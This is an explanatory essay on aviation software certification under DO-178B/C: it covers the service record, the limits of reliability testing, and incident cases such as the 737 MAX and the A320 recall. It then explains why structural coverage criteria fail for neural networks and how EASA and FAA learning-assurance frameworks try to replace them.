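Experiments can compare sets of tests, but only service experience can show whether airplanes approved under these standards are safe. Most of that experience is with DO-178B and its predecessors, because authorities did not recognise DO-178C until 2013 and airliners stay in service for decades.

### How good the record is

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. At a little over two hours a flight, that is roughly one fatal accident per 13 million flight hours.

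Software is rarely among the causes of aircraft accidents. Rushby (2011) reported in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. He also credited software with the largest recent gain in safety. Enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which alert disoriented crews before they fly into terrain, have largely eliminated a type of accident that once caused half of all aviation deaths.

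The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from the accident record of airliners that predate software. They had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so dividing by 100 gives one in a billion hours for each.

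Rushby's statement is now too broad, because flight-control software pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. It is still true that no published investigation has identified code that failed to meet its requirements as the main cause of a fatal airliner crash.

Counting only crashes also makes the software look more reliable than it is. Rushby listed one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents in which software played a part. The programs involved had flown for far less than a billion hours, so he estimated the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software at about one in ten million hours, "or worse".

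### Why testing cannot confirm one failure in a billion hours

Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a program's failure rate is below λ per hour takes about 4.6/λ hours of operation without a failure, according to the formula that assessors use for software "proven in use". For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years on one machine. A single failure during that time would raise the total to 6.6 billion hours.

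Butler and Finelli reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Just waiting for its first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

They also examined a common shortcut, the reliability growth model. Testers fix each bug as they find it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the curve. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that reads its inputs ten times a second would need that chance to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. On the fitted curve, testers would reach that figure after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

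Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for someone with no prior opinion about a system, t₀ hours without failure imply a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that it will survive another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the system therefore has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the next billion. They did not consider the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour absurd, because even a system that meets it has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

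Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests feasible. But Littlewood and Strigini later pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the limit then becomes how far anyone can trust the simulator and the program that checks the results.

Service hours accumulate faster than test hours, but still too slowly to support the billion-hour figure. Airlines together fly about 90 million hours a year, so a program installed on every airliner in the world would need 33 years without failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, and about 51 years for 99 per cent. Authorities knew about this gap when they approved the A320, the first airliner with digital flight controls. *Design for validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that his agency could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

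### Where the fault lay

Investigators' reports and mandatory safety orders provide the best public evidence of how approved software goes wrong. These are the best-known cases.

| Event | Harm | Where the fault mainly lay | Did the software meet its requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa A320, Warsaw, 1993 | 2 deaths | Requirement | Yes |
| Malaysia Airlines 124, Boeing 777, 2005 | None | Requirement, exposed by two hardware failures | Nobody had specified a test for the case |
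| Qantas 72, Airbus A330, 2008 | At least 119 injured | Requirement and safety assessment, exposed by faulty hardware | Yes |
| Boeing 787 generator counter, 2015 | None; found in a laboratory | Code | Unclear |
| Airbus A400M, Seville, 2015 | 4 deaths | Data | Apparently |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths | Safety assessment | Flight controls yes, a warning display no |
| JetBlue A320, 2025 | 22 minor injuries | Software that failed to contain a suspected hardware upset | Not established |

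At Warsaw, the crew expected wind shear and landed fast, banked slightly to the right, on a wet runway. The right gear touched down nine seconds before the left. During those seconds the left gear carried no load and its wheels were not turning, while the right wheels were aquaplaning. This is the input TFTF of the spoiler rule, for which the expected result in test T9 is "retract". The spoilers stayed down, as the requirement specified, and the airplane ran off the end of the runway. More testing against the same requirement would only have confirmed this behaviour. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but listed the design of the braking logic as a factor.

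A Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth in 2005 when it pitched up, rose to about 41,000 feet and slowed almost to a stall. Its motion-sensing unit contained several accelerometers so it could keep working if one failed. One had failed in 2001, and the unit had ignored it since then. When another failed, the software began using the first one again. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the test requirements did not include this combination of events, so nobody had tested it.

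The same bureau investigated Qantas Flight 72, an A330 that twice pitched down violently at cruising altitude. One of its three air data units was sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When the flight-control computers detected a spike, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted new data. They therefore accepted a second spike if it arrived just as that period ended. The designers had not foreseen spikes with that spacing, and the safety assessment had not fully considered them. The bureau knew of no other such event in 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. One event in that time is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is acceptable for a hazardous failure condition but 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

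The Boeing 787's generator control units had a fault that was probably a coding error. Each unit contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which is how long it takes to count 2³¹ hundredths of a second. If the units had started together, they would all shut down together and the airplane would lose its main electrical power. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch the airplane's electrical power off and on at least every 120 days. Structural coverage could not have revealed the fault, because a short test can execute the statement that increments the counter without reaching the overflow. DO-178C calls for robustness tests of overflow protection in time-related functions, and a tester who set the counter close to its limit would have found the problem in minutes.

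An A400M military transport crashed near Seville on its first flight. According to press accounts, chiefly from Reuters, an engine software installation had erased the calibration data that the control computers of three engines needed to interpret torque readings. The computers were designed to warn the crew only after the airplane reached 400 feet. DO-178C added objectives for verifying data files of this kind, but verifying a file does not prevent it from being erased during a software installation. A data error also contributed to the 1997 crash of Korean Air Flight 801 in Guam, though Rushby notes that the misconfigured database in that case was on the ground.

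### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crews lost control.

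The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash traced the design to Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds. Boeing's assessors therefore classified such an activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. The ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe does not cover major conditions, so using one sensor satisfied the rules. The assessors had not tested the failure in a simulator together with all the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. The classification is an input to DO-178C, and MCAS code that implemented its requirements perfectly would still have crashed both airplanes.

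The same airplane also comes closest to being a counterexample to aviation's good record on code, because software that failed its requirement contributed to a fatal crash, though it was not the main cause. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In May 2019 the company acknowledged that the display software delivered to it did not meet this requirement, because the warning worked only on airplanes with an optional indicator. A test with the indicator absent would have exposed the error. The procedure for judging known problems also failed, since Boeing had discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and left the correction for a later update. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the contributing factors because it could have helped mechanics find the badly calibrated sensor before the fatal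 flight.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, this happened during what was likely a switchover between elevator aileron computers, which move the control surfaces on the tail and wings. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries.

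Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that the suspected cause is a single event upset, in which one particle of radiation changes a value in a computer's memory. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), located the weakness in one type of computer running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same type of computer were not affected. In the worst case, the fault could move the elevators hard enough to overstress the airframe.

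Airbus issued the alert on 28 November, 29 days after the incident. EASA and the FAA made it mandatory the same day, and around 6,000 airplanes needed a fix before they could carry passengers again. For most, this meant reverting to the previous software version, which took about three hours.

In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. It keeps the ban on L104, accepts other unaffected computers as replacements, and still describes the malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". EASA was firmer in its announcement of the directive, stating that a software update had introduced the susceptibility. The US investigation was still open when Daniels wrote.

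A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* points out that both authorities have long required avionics to withstand radiation upsets, and that DO-178C's companion volume suggests remedies such as keeping three copies of critical data. Neither the alert nor the directive describes what changed in L104. But a change could weaken such protection without any test failing, because ordinary requirements-based tests run on intact memory. A test reveals the loss of a safeguard only if a requirement specifies the safeguard and the tester deliberately corrupts the data.

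### Why so many faults are in the requirements

Rushby concluded that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He thought the weak point was the step from system requirements to high-level software requirements, where safety engineers hand over to programmers. Leveson, who co-wrote the HETE-2 study, made the same claim about software accidents in general in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In her view, such accidents usually happen when software does what its designers intended in a situation they had not considered. She therefore wants engineers to start by identifying which commands would be dangerous and in what circumstances, instead of treating safety as the absence of component failures.

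This pattern is what one would expect if DO-178B worked, because a standard that is good at matching code to requirements removes coding errors but leaves errors in the requirements. Accident reports cannot show that the code is free of coding errors, however, since they omit those that never cause an incident. German's review of the C-130J's code found anomalies even in level A software.

Investigators can also describe almost any software fault as a missing requirement. Nobody wrote a requirement that the 787's control units keep working on day 249, but most engineers would still call the overflow a bug. Rushby attributes the Boeing 777 event to requirements, whereas the Australian investigators described an anomaly in the software. The evidence strongly supports the view that requirements are the larger problem, but the claim of "none from programming errors" depends partly on how faults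 are classified, and the 737 MAX display fault contradicts it.

### The argument DO-178C leaves unstated

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DO-178C does not contain one, so Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument that its objectives imply. They separated the argument's conclusions, its evidence, and its "warrants", which are the reasons the evidence should support the conclusions.

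At level D, the top conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two claims about the product support it: the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements, and the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. Further claims about planning, the adequacy of the verification, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority give reasons for confidence in those two. Level C adds low-level requirements and software architecture between the high-level requirements and the program, while levels B and A add only more reasons for confidence.

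Software verification under DO-178C depends on system requirements and a safety process that the standard does not cover. At Warsaw the system requirement did not suit the landing, and on the 737 MAX the safety assessment was wrong. Stronger evidence from software verification would not have helped in either case.

The argument also has a gap in the middle. Catastrophic conditions come with a numerical target, but the objectives concern correctness, and level A simply asks for more evidence of it. Rushby bridges the gap with an idea he credits to Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. A program is "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but more verification makes it more probable. The chance of failure is then at most the product of two numbers:

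P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that software has flaws and test it until the chance that flawed software fails is below about one in a thousand. Aviation authorities in effect assume that flawed software will fail, and rely entirely on the chance of flaws being low. On that assumption, level A software that failed only once in a billion hours would need to have about a one-in-a-billion chance of being imperfect, and Rushby did not believe the chance was that low. He started instead from his estimate of one failure in ten million hours. He thought it plausible that the huge amount of testing on complete airplanes, for which developers claim no credit under DO-178B, already keeps the chance that an imperfect program fails below one in a thousand. These figures imply about one chance in 10,000 that a level A program is imperfect.

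Even an estimate of one in 10,000 may be too optimistic. If the industry has approved a few thousand programs at the highest levels, that rate implies that probably none of them has a dangerous flaw, but the table above already contains several that do.

### Why the record is good

Rushby gives the standard much of the credit for keeping airplanes safe. He thinks its demands are sound because they come from experience, and that companies and authorities apply them diligently. But some of the flaws in the incident reports seemed so blatant to him that he wondered how the software had passed, which suggests that other things also keep airplanes safe.

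Redundancy is one safeguard. On the JetBlue flight, the autopilot remained engaged and restored level flight within seconds. But identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, as in the 787's generator controls. Having separate teams write different versions helps less than one might hope, because in the experiments Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, the versions often failed on the same difficult inputs.

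Airliners also change slowly and resemble one another, so lessons from one type usually apply to the next. A few companies with long experience build most of the critical systems, and Boeing and Airbus have traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. Rushby worried in 2011 that outsourcing was weakening this. The worst failures since then involved the two most experienced manufacturers, so experience is evidently not enough to prevent such failures.

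The evidence for learning from incidents is stronger. An event with 22 minor injuries led to action on thousands of airplanes within a month. Learning was too slow after the Lion Air 737 MAX crash. Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for countering a runaway nose-down command, but MCAS remained unchanged, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed four months later.

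In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), a report on a workshop about whether safety standards work, Graydon and Holloway were unconvinced by the argument that aviation's safety record shows its standards work. Careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe systems, even if following the standard doesn't make the systems safer. Nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and stories of lenient assessors suggest that what counts as compliance varies from place to place. Several workshop participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. McDermid and Rae asked in the title of a 2014 paper how systems got so safe without adequate analysis methods.

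A process's good record is also weaker evidence about its next product than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for someone with no prior opinion who has seen a method succeed n times out of n. That person should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the chance that the next product will fall short is still 1 in 22. This calculation assumes the next product resembles the earlier ones, and a new kind of system may not.

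The most defensible conclusion is that DO-178B, as applied by experienced companies within a wider safety system, has kept coding errors from being a leading cause of fatal accidents. The record does not show how much of this is due to the standard rather than to the companies and the wider system, and it provides even less evidence about any single objective, such as MC/DC. Another industry that adopted the objectives without aviation's accident investigators, redundancy and separate safety assessment would have little reason to expect the same results.

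### What data would settle the question

Accidents are too rare to be a basis for comparing standards or software levels. Faults discovered after approval are much more common, and companies already record them in problem reports. For each fault, a useful study would need the software level, how long the program had been in service, whether the mistake arose in the requirements, design, code or data, and which objective should have caught it. It would also need the size of each program, and the companies would have to count faults in the same way. Graydon and Holloway warn that one company may log every fault while another logs only those found after unit testing.

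With such data, researchers could run a test that McDermid proposed at the workshop to check whether standards work better at higher levels. If level A software had no fewer serious faults per thousand lines than level B software of similar difficulty, the additional evidence required at level A would be hard to defend. German's uncontrolled comparison on the C-130J suggests that level A software does not have fewer such faults.

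Researchers could also examine individual objectives by recording which activity found each fault during development. If coverage analysis regularly found serious faults that requirements reviews and tests had missed, its value would be clear. Experiments with planted faults could supplement these records. Surveys could establish whether different assessors would accept the same evidence.

The main obstacle is that companies fear rivals or litigants would use the data. Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted intermediary that would collect the figures, remove identifying details and pass them to researchers. They also want the committees that write standards to define what it means for a standard to work. A standard could reduce uncertainty about safety, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent developers out, or give authorities the leverage to demand improvements, and testing for each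 of these effects would require different data.

### What is known about IEC 61508 systems

Industry has no equivalent of aviation's public record. Plant owners rarely publish failures of safety controllers, and no international body routinely investigates them. The most widely quoted figures come from *Out of Control*, a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. It attributed 15 of them to inadequate specification, seven to changes after commissioning, five to design and implementation, five to operation and maintenance, and two to installation and commissioning. The sample is small, predates IEC 61508, and covers hardware as well as software. Specification is nevertheless the largest category, as in aviation.

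These figures do not show whether applying the standard reduces failures. Littlewood and Strigini, like Ladkin, found little hard evidence for the recommended practices. In 2011 they called it astonishing that the standard's users still could not agree on what reliability a SIL allows them to claim. Reliability requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, designed some 20 years earlier, was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in ten million, while the limit for a proposed new British reactor was one in a billion.

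## Why the criteria do not fit neural networks, and what aviation puts in their place

Everything in that record concerns programs that people wrote to meet requirements, or that tools generated from people's models. For a neural network, programmers write only a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers and passes the results through layers of simple units called neurons. The network's behavior depends on those numbers, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The aviation industry wants networks mainly for tasks such as finding a runway in a camera image, for which nobody knows how to write the rules.

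### Full coverage of a faulty network

The spoiler rule is simple enough to build by hand as a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, two neurons and an output are enough:

- h₁ = max(0, A + L + R − 2)
- h₂ = max(0, A + W − 1)
- extend the spoilers if h₁ + h₂ > 0.5

Neuron h₁ is above zero only if the spoilers are armed and both gears are loaded, and h₂ only if the spoilers are armed and the wheels are fast. For all sixteen input combinations, the network gives the command that HLR-1 requires.

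The program that runs the network needs a loop to add up each neuron's inputs, a line that replaces a negative sum with zero, and a comparison with 0.5. Each of its decisions has only one condition. Two tests, FFFF and TTTF, run every line and take every decision both ways, so they achieve statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC, while the handwritten rule needed five tests.

Changing the −2 to −1 makes the spoilers rise when they are armed and only one gear is loaded, and when they are disarmed and both gears are loaded. Both tests still pass, and coverage is still 100 per cent because the code has not changed.

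A reviewer could find this error because −2 has a meaning in a network built by hand. Training would more likely produce values such as 0.83 and −1.47, and many other sets of values would work equally well. DO-178C has objectives for data files, but they help only if somebody can state what each value should be. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that estimates an airplane's position on the runway from images of 8 by 16 pixels. Its layers are tiny by current standards, but no requirement explains any of the 2,290 learned numbers they contain.

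Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Structural coverage could expose the forgotten debugging line in the spoiler software because that line was separate code that never ran, but in a network, unwanted behaviour comes from the same numbers as wanted behaviour.

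### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers tried to adapt coverage to neural networks by measuring neurons. In 2017 Pei and colleagues introduced a testing tool called DeepXplore and, with it, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) likens neuron coverage to statement coverage. It is about as weak, since in the spoiler network the single test TTTT switches on both neurons and the faulty version still passes. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs reached close to 100 per cent neuron coverage in experiments. Later criteria divided each neuron's output range into sections and required at least one test to produce an output in each.

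Sun and colleagues modelled four stricter criteria on MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Neurons in one layer serve as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision, and the tests must show that each condition can affect the decision by itself. The tests FFFF, TTTF and TFFT achieve this between the two neurons of the spoiler network and its output, but the faulty version passes all three. Applying the criterion from the inputs to the neurons as well would catch the error, but only because "armed" and "left gear loaded" mean something to a tester, unlike a single pixel in a runway image.

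Two papers then questioned whether such coverage finds faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), by Li and colleagues, described a preliminary study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. These turned up throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse there. Li and colleagues concluded that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples rather than from high coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, found that raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the inputs less natural.

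These experiments mostly used coverage as a target, which also gave poor results on conventional avionics. But neuron coverage is no better as a check. Engineers found the paddle error on HETE-2 because they could read a comparison that was never true and ask what it was for. A neuron that never switches on does not point to a missing requirement, because nobody assigned it a purpose.

Neural Coverage, a criterion proposed in 2023, performed best in its inventors' own experiments. It adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that its value can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two tests. The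 inventors avoid this by counting only tests that increase the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Whatever its use in research, the measure can't serve as a completion criterion, because it has no maximum at which a team could stop testing.

The evidence for these criteria is no better for language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) tested neuron criteria on models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The tests started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added altered copies. Some alterations, such as "Htow" for "How", left the answer unchanged, while others, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made it wrong. A measure that responds to errors should rise much more for the second kind, but the difference averaged about 0.3 percentage points over 33 combinations of criterion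 and model type. At the lowest threshold, the original inputs already gave BERT 100 per cent neuron coverage.

Ren and colleagues found that coverage increased with the variety of the inputs in 26 of the 33 combinations. Coverage may therefore help a team notice that its tests are too alike. The models they tested are small and old compared with those in use in 2026, and larger models take more computation to measure.

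### What learning assurance requires

In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA argued that assurance should shift to the data, the learning process and its verification. It called this "learning assurance", which applies the idea of development assurance to errors in learning from data. The model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle inputs it was not trained on.

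EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped development process for neural networks. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds a second V for learning, so engineers verify the trained model before they turn it into airborne software, and then verify that software. The code around the network, including the loop that does the arithmetic, is still ordinary software under DO-178C and subject to the usual coverage objectives.

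Engineers begin with the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the network should work. For a runway network, this might include day and night, dry and wet surfaces, and positions up to ten metres from the centre line. The domain limits what they have to test, so it partly serves as a requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes it as crucial to the developer's argument, but notes that regulators have not yet said which tools and methods would satisfy EASA's objectives.

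Training examples largely replace low-level requirements, so they need requirements of their own. The data set must be complete, with examples from the whole domain, and representative, with examples in proportions that match real operation. Labels must also be correct, because a network trained on wrong positions will learn to report wrong positions.

To check completeness, an analyst could divide the domain into four lighting conditions, three runway surfaces, five bands of position and five of heading, then count the images in each of the 300 cells. This soon becomes impractical as factors are added. Five more factors with four values each would make 307,200 cells, more than the number of images in the runway data set (about 206,000). EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, from a two-year research project, offers a grid for choosing methods to check completeness and representativeness.

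The runway data set also covers some operating conditions and leaves out others. The images come from a flight simulator, with one type of airplane on one runway. Morning, afternoon, night and overcast conditions each account for about a quarter of the images, but there is no category for rain or snow. Whether a quarter is the right share for night depends on when the airplane will fly.

Engineers set performance targets for the trained model and measure it against them on data not used in training. Paul and colleagues report mean squared errors for several versions of the runway network, where lower is better.

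| Lighting in the test images | Network trained on afternoon images | Network trained on all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.27 | 3.73 |
| Morning | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Overcast | 3.27 | 2.73 |
| Night | 68.90 | 15.74 |

The first network would look satisfactory to a team that tested it only by day. Adding night images to the training data cuts the night error by more than three-quarters, but the remaining error is still four to six times that in other conditions. The figures combine errors in position and heading, so they do not show how many metres the airplane might be from the centre line.

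**Generalisation.** EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs than on its test data. The simplest limit uses the same arithmetic as "proven in use" claims. Even if the runway network made no unacceptable error on any of its 26,396 test images, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below about one in 8,800. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but images taken one second apart on the same runway are not. Performance on samples is the main evidence for a learned model, so the limits on what testing can demonstrate apply here too.

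**Robustness.** Small changes in the input, such as camera noise or a slight tilt, should not cause large changes in the output. Engineers can state this as a condition: for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε, the output may differ by at most δ. They can test the condition on samples or, for small networks, try to prove it. The runway network uses shrunken images so that a proof tool called Marabou could analyse it. Robustness doesn't imply accuracy, because a network that always reported "on the centre line" would be perfectly robust.

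Neural networks are usually trained on powerful computers with software unsuited to aircraft. Converting the trained model to run on an airborne computer can round its numbers or change the order of calculations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires developers to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the model. This requirement resembles the level A check on machine code that cannot be traced to source code, but it applies to the model's overall performance.

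**Monitoring in use.** A model can become less accurate without changing, for example if an airline fits a new camera or starts flying to snowy airports. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect this drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report, also considers run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the system in flight and a safer fallback can take over. The monitor might be conventional software that DO-178C can cover in full.

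### How far the rules have got

The planned common standard, ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, is meant to do for learned models what DO-178C does for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented to the FAA that August, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for anything stricter than level C. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds", so someone has to set those thresholds for each system.

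The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the document would arrive too late for its own rulemaking, while the FAA objected to the document's emphasis on the development process and wanted more evaluation of the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in input and completeness of data, and then show that the installed system meets them.

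In Europe, EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, responds to the European Union's AI Act, and should maintain the current level of safety. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper for regulators mentions only the first proposal.

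EASA's concept papers give more detailed technical guidance. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper in its current plan, and comments closed on 12 August. Exploring a use in a concept paper does not mean approving it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B.

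Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objecting to "black box" systems whose processing nobody can understand or track. EASA's framework requires explanations suited to engineers and to users, and extra safety measures when the model cannot be fully understood.

The FAA has worked from individual projects. In one project, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network to replace a slower conventional algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network carries little risk because it is at level D and a pilot makes the decision. It should also be easier to test, because the original algorithm can supply an expected answer for any input. The FAA and Collins agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The example may not transfer well to perception, because most camera images have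 no such reference answer.

Other industries are writing similar documents. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. ISO/IEC TS 22440 addresses AI in the kinds of safety functions that IEC 61508 covers.

### A runway network at level A

Paul and colleagues tried to build the argument that a level A network would need. Their FAA-sponsored report is research, not FAA policy. Their hypothetical system steers an airplane along the runway centre line after touchdown, possibly with no pilot able to take over. Losing this function or steering wrongly could be catastrophic. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit with an input filter and a network that estimates the airplane's heading and distance from the centre line. A flight management system compares the three units' estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

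The report includes four requirements, here in shortened form:

- System: the unit shall compute the angle between the airplane's centre line and the runway's during approach and landing.
- High-level: the network shall compute this angle when it receives a filtered image.
- Low-level, derived: the training data shall include every known non-adversarial variation in the input that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions.
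- Flight management system: announce a failure when the values from all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

These requirements would not pass the reviews applied to conventional ones. The first two give no tolerance, so an answer off by ten degrees would satisfy them. They omit the distance from the centre line, although the network computes it. They also cover the approach, while the training images show an airplane already moving along the runway. Paul and colleagues call the training-data requirement notional and do not assess its quality. They study the argument that such requirements would have to support.

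That argument uses the Overarching Properties, three conditions that the FAA and NASA are considering for unconventional software as an alternative to existing standards. Holloway, who helped reconstruct DO-178C's unstated argument, defined them in 2019. Unlike DO-178C's, this argument is explicit from the start, and each claim depends on premises that need separate evidence.

*Intent* means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. For the runway network, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, the training data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions, and nobody may use the network outside those conditions. All this depends on listing the conditions properly, a task Paul and colleagues give to customers, engineers and regulators together. The Warsaw accident and Qantas Flight 72 show that experienced people can miss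 a condition, and a camera encounters far more conditions than a wheel sensor.

*Correctness* means that the implementation does what the requirements state under those conditions. Engineers verify the trained model and then the installed one, using qualification data kept separate from the development data. The critical assumption is that the qualification data represent real landings. Nobody can collect every possible image, so whether the data are "sufficiently representative" is a matter of judgement. The published test images would not meet this standard for a real airplane, because they come from the same simulated runway as the training images.

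*Innocuity* means that anything in the implementation beyond what the requirements call for has no unacceptable impact. Teams following DO-178C pursue a similar aim by looking for code without a requirement. Nobody can pick out the surplus parts of a network, so Paul and colleagues argue from its failures instead. If assessors identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable result, and a requirement on the component or on the equipment downstream mitigates each one, no part of the network can cause such a result.

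The logic is valid, but it depends on assessors having found every failure condition of such a system, which Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote is hard to prove. The Innocuity argument has no equivalent of structural coverage to catch what people overlooked, because it starts from the assessors' list and not from the code.

It also relies on the protections around the network. The input filter blocks images unlike the training data, but the network then produces no output. If fog affected all three cameras, the filters would replace misleading data with no data, and the hazard assessment classes both as catastrophic. The filter cannot help when an image looks normal but the network produces a wrong output.

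For that case, the design relies on comparing three networks. Suppose each is badly wrong on one image in a thousand. If their errors were independent, at least two would be badly wrong on the same image about three times in a million. If they all failed on the same images, that rate would be one in a thousand. Networks trained on similar images of a dark runway may share even more weaknesses than the separately written programs that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed. If "all three disagree" means that no two values match, the warning would never trigger when two networks make the same mistake. A warning also cannot keep the airplane under control when no human can take over.

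Paul and colleagues present three redundant units as a simple example, not the only solution, and leave several questions for further work. They ask how to define an abnormal image so that a filter can recognise it, how to test whether data are representative, how to assign a probability to a network's failures, and how to detect them in flight. An approver would need answers to all four before accepting the network at level A, because each answer supports at least one premise of the safety argument.

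## Using such criteria for high-stakes tasks done by AI systems

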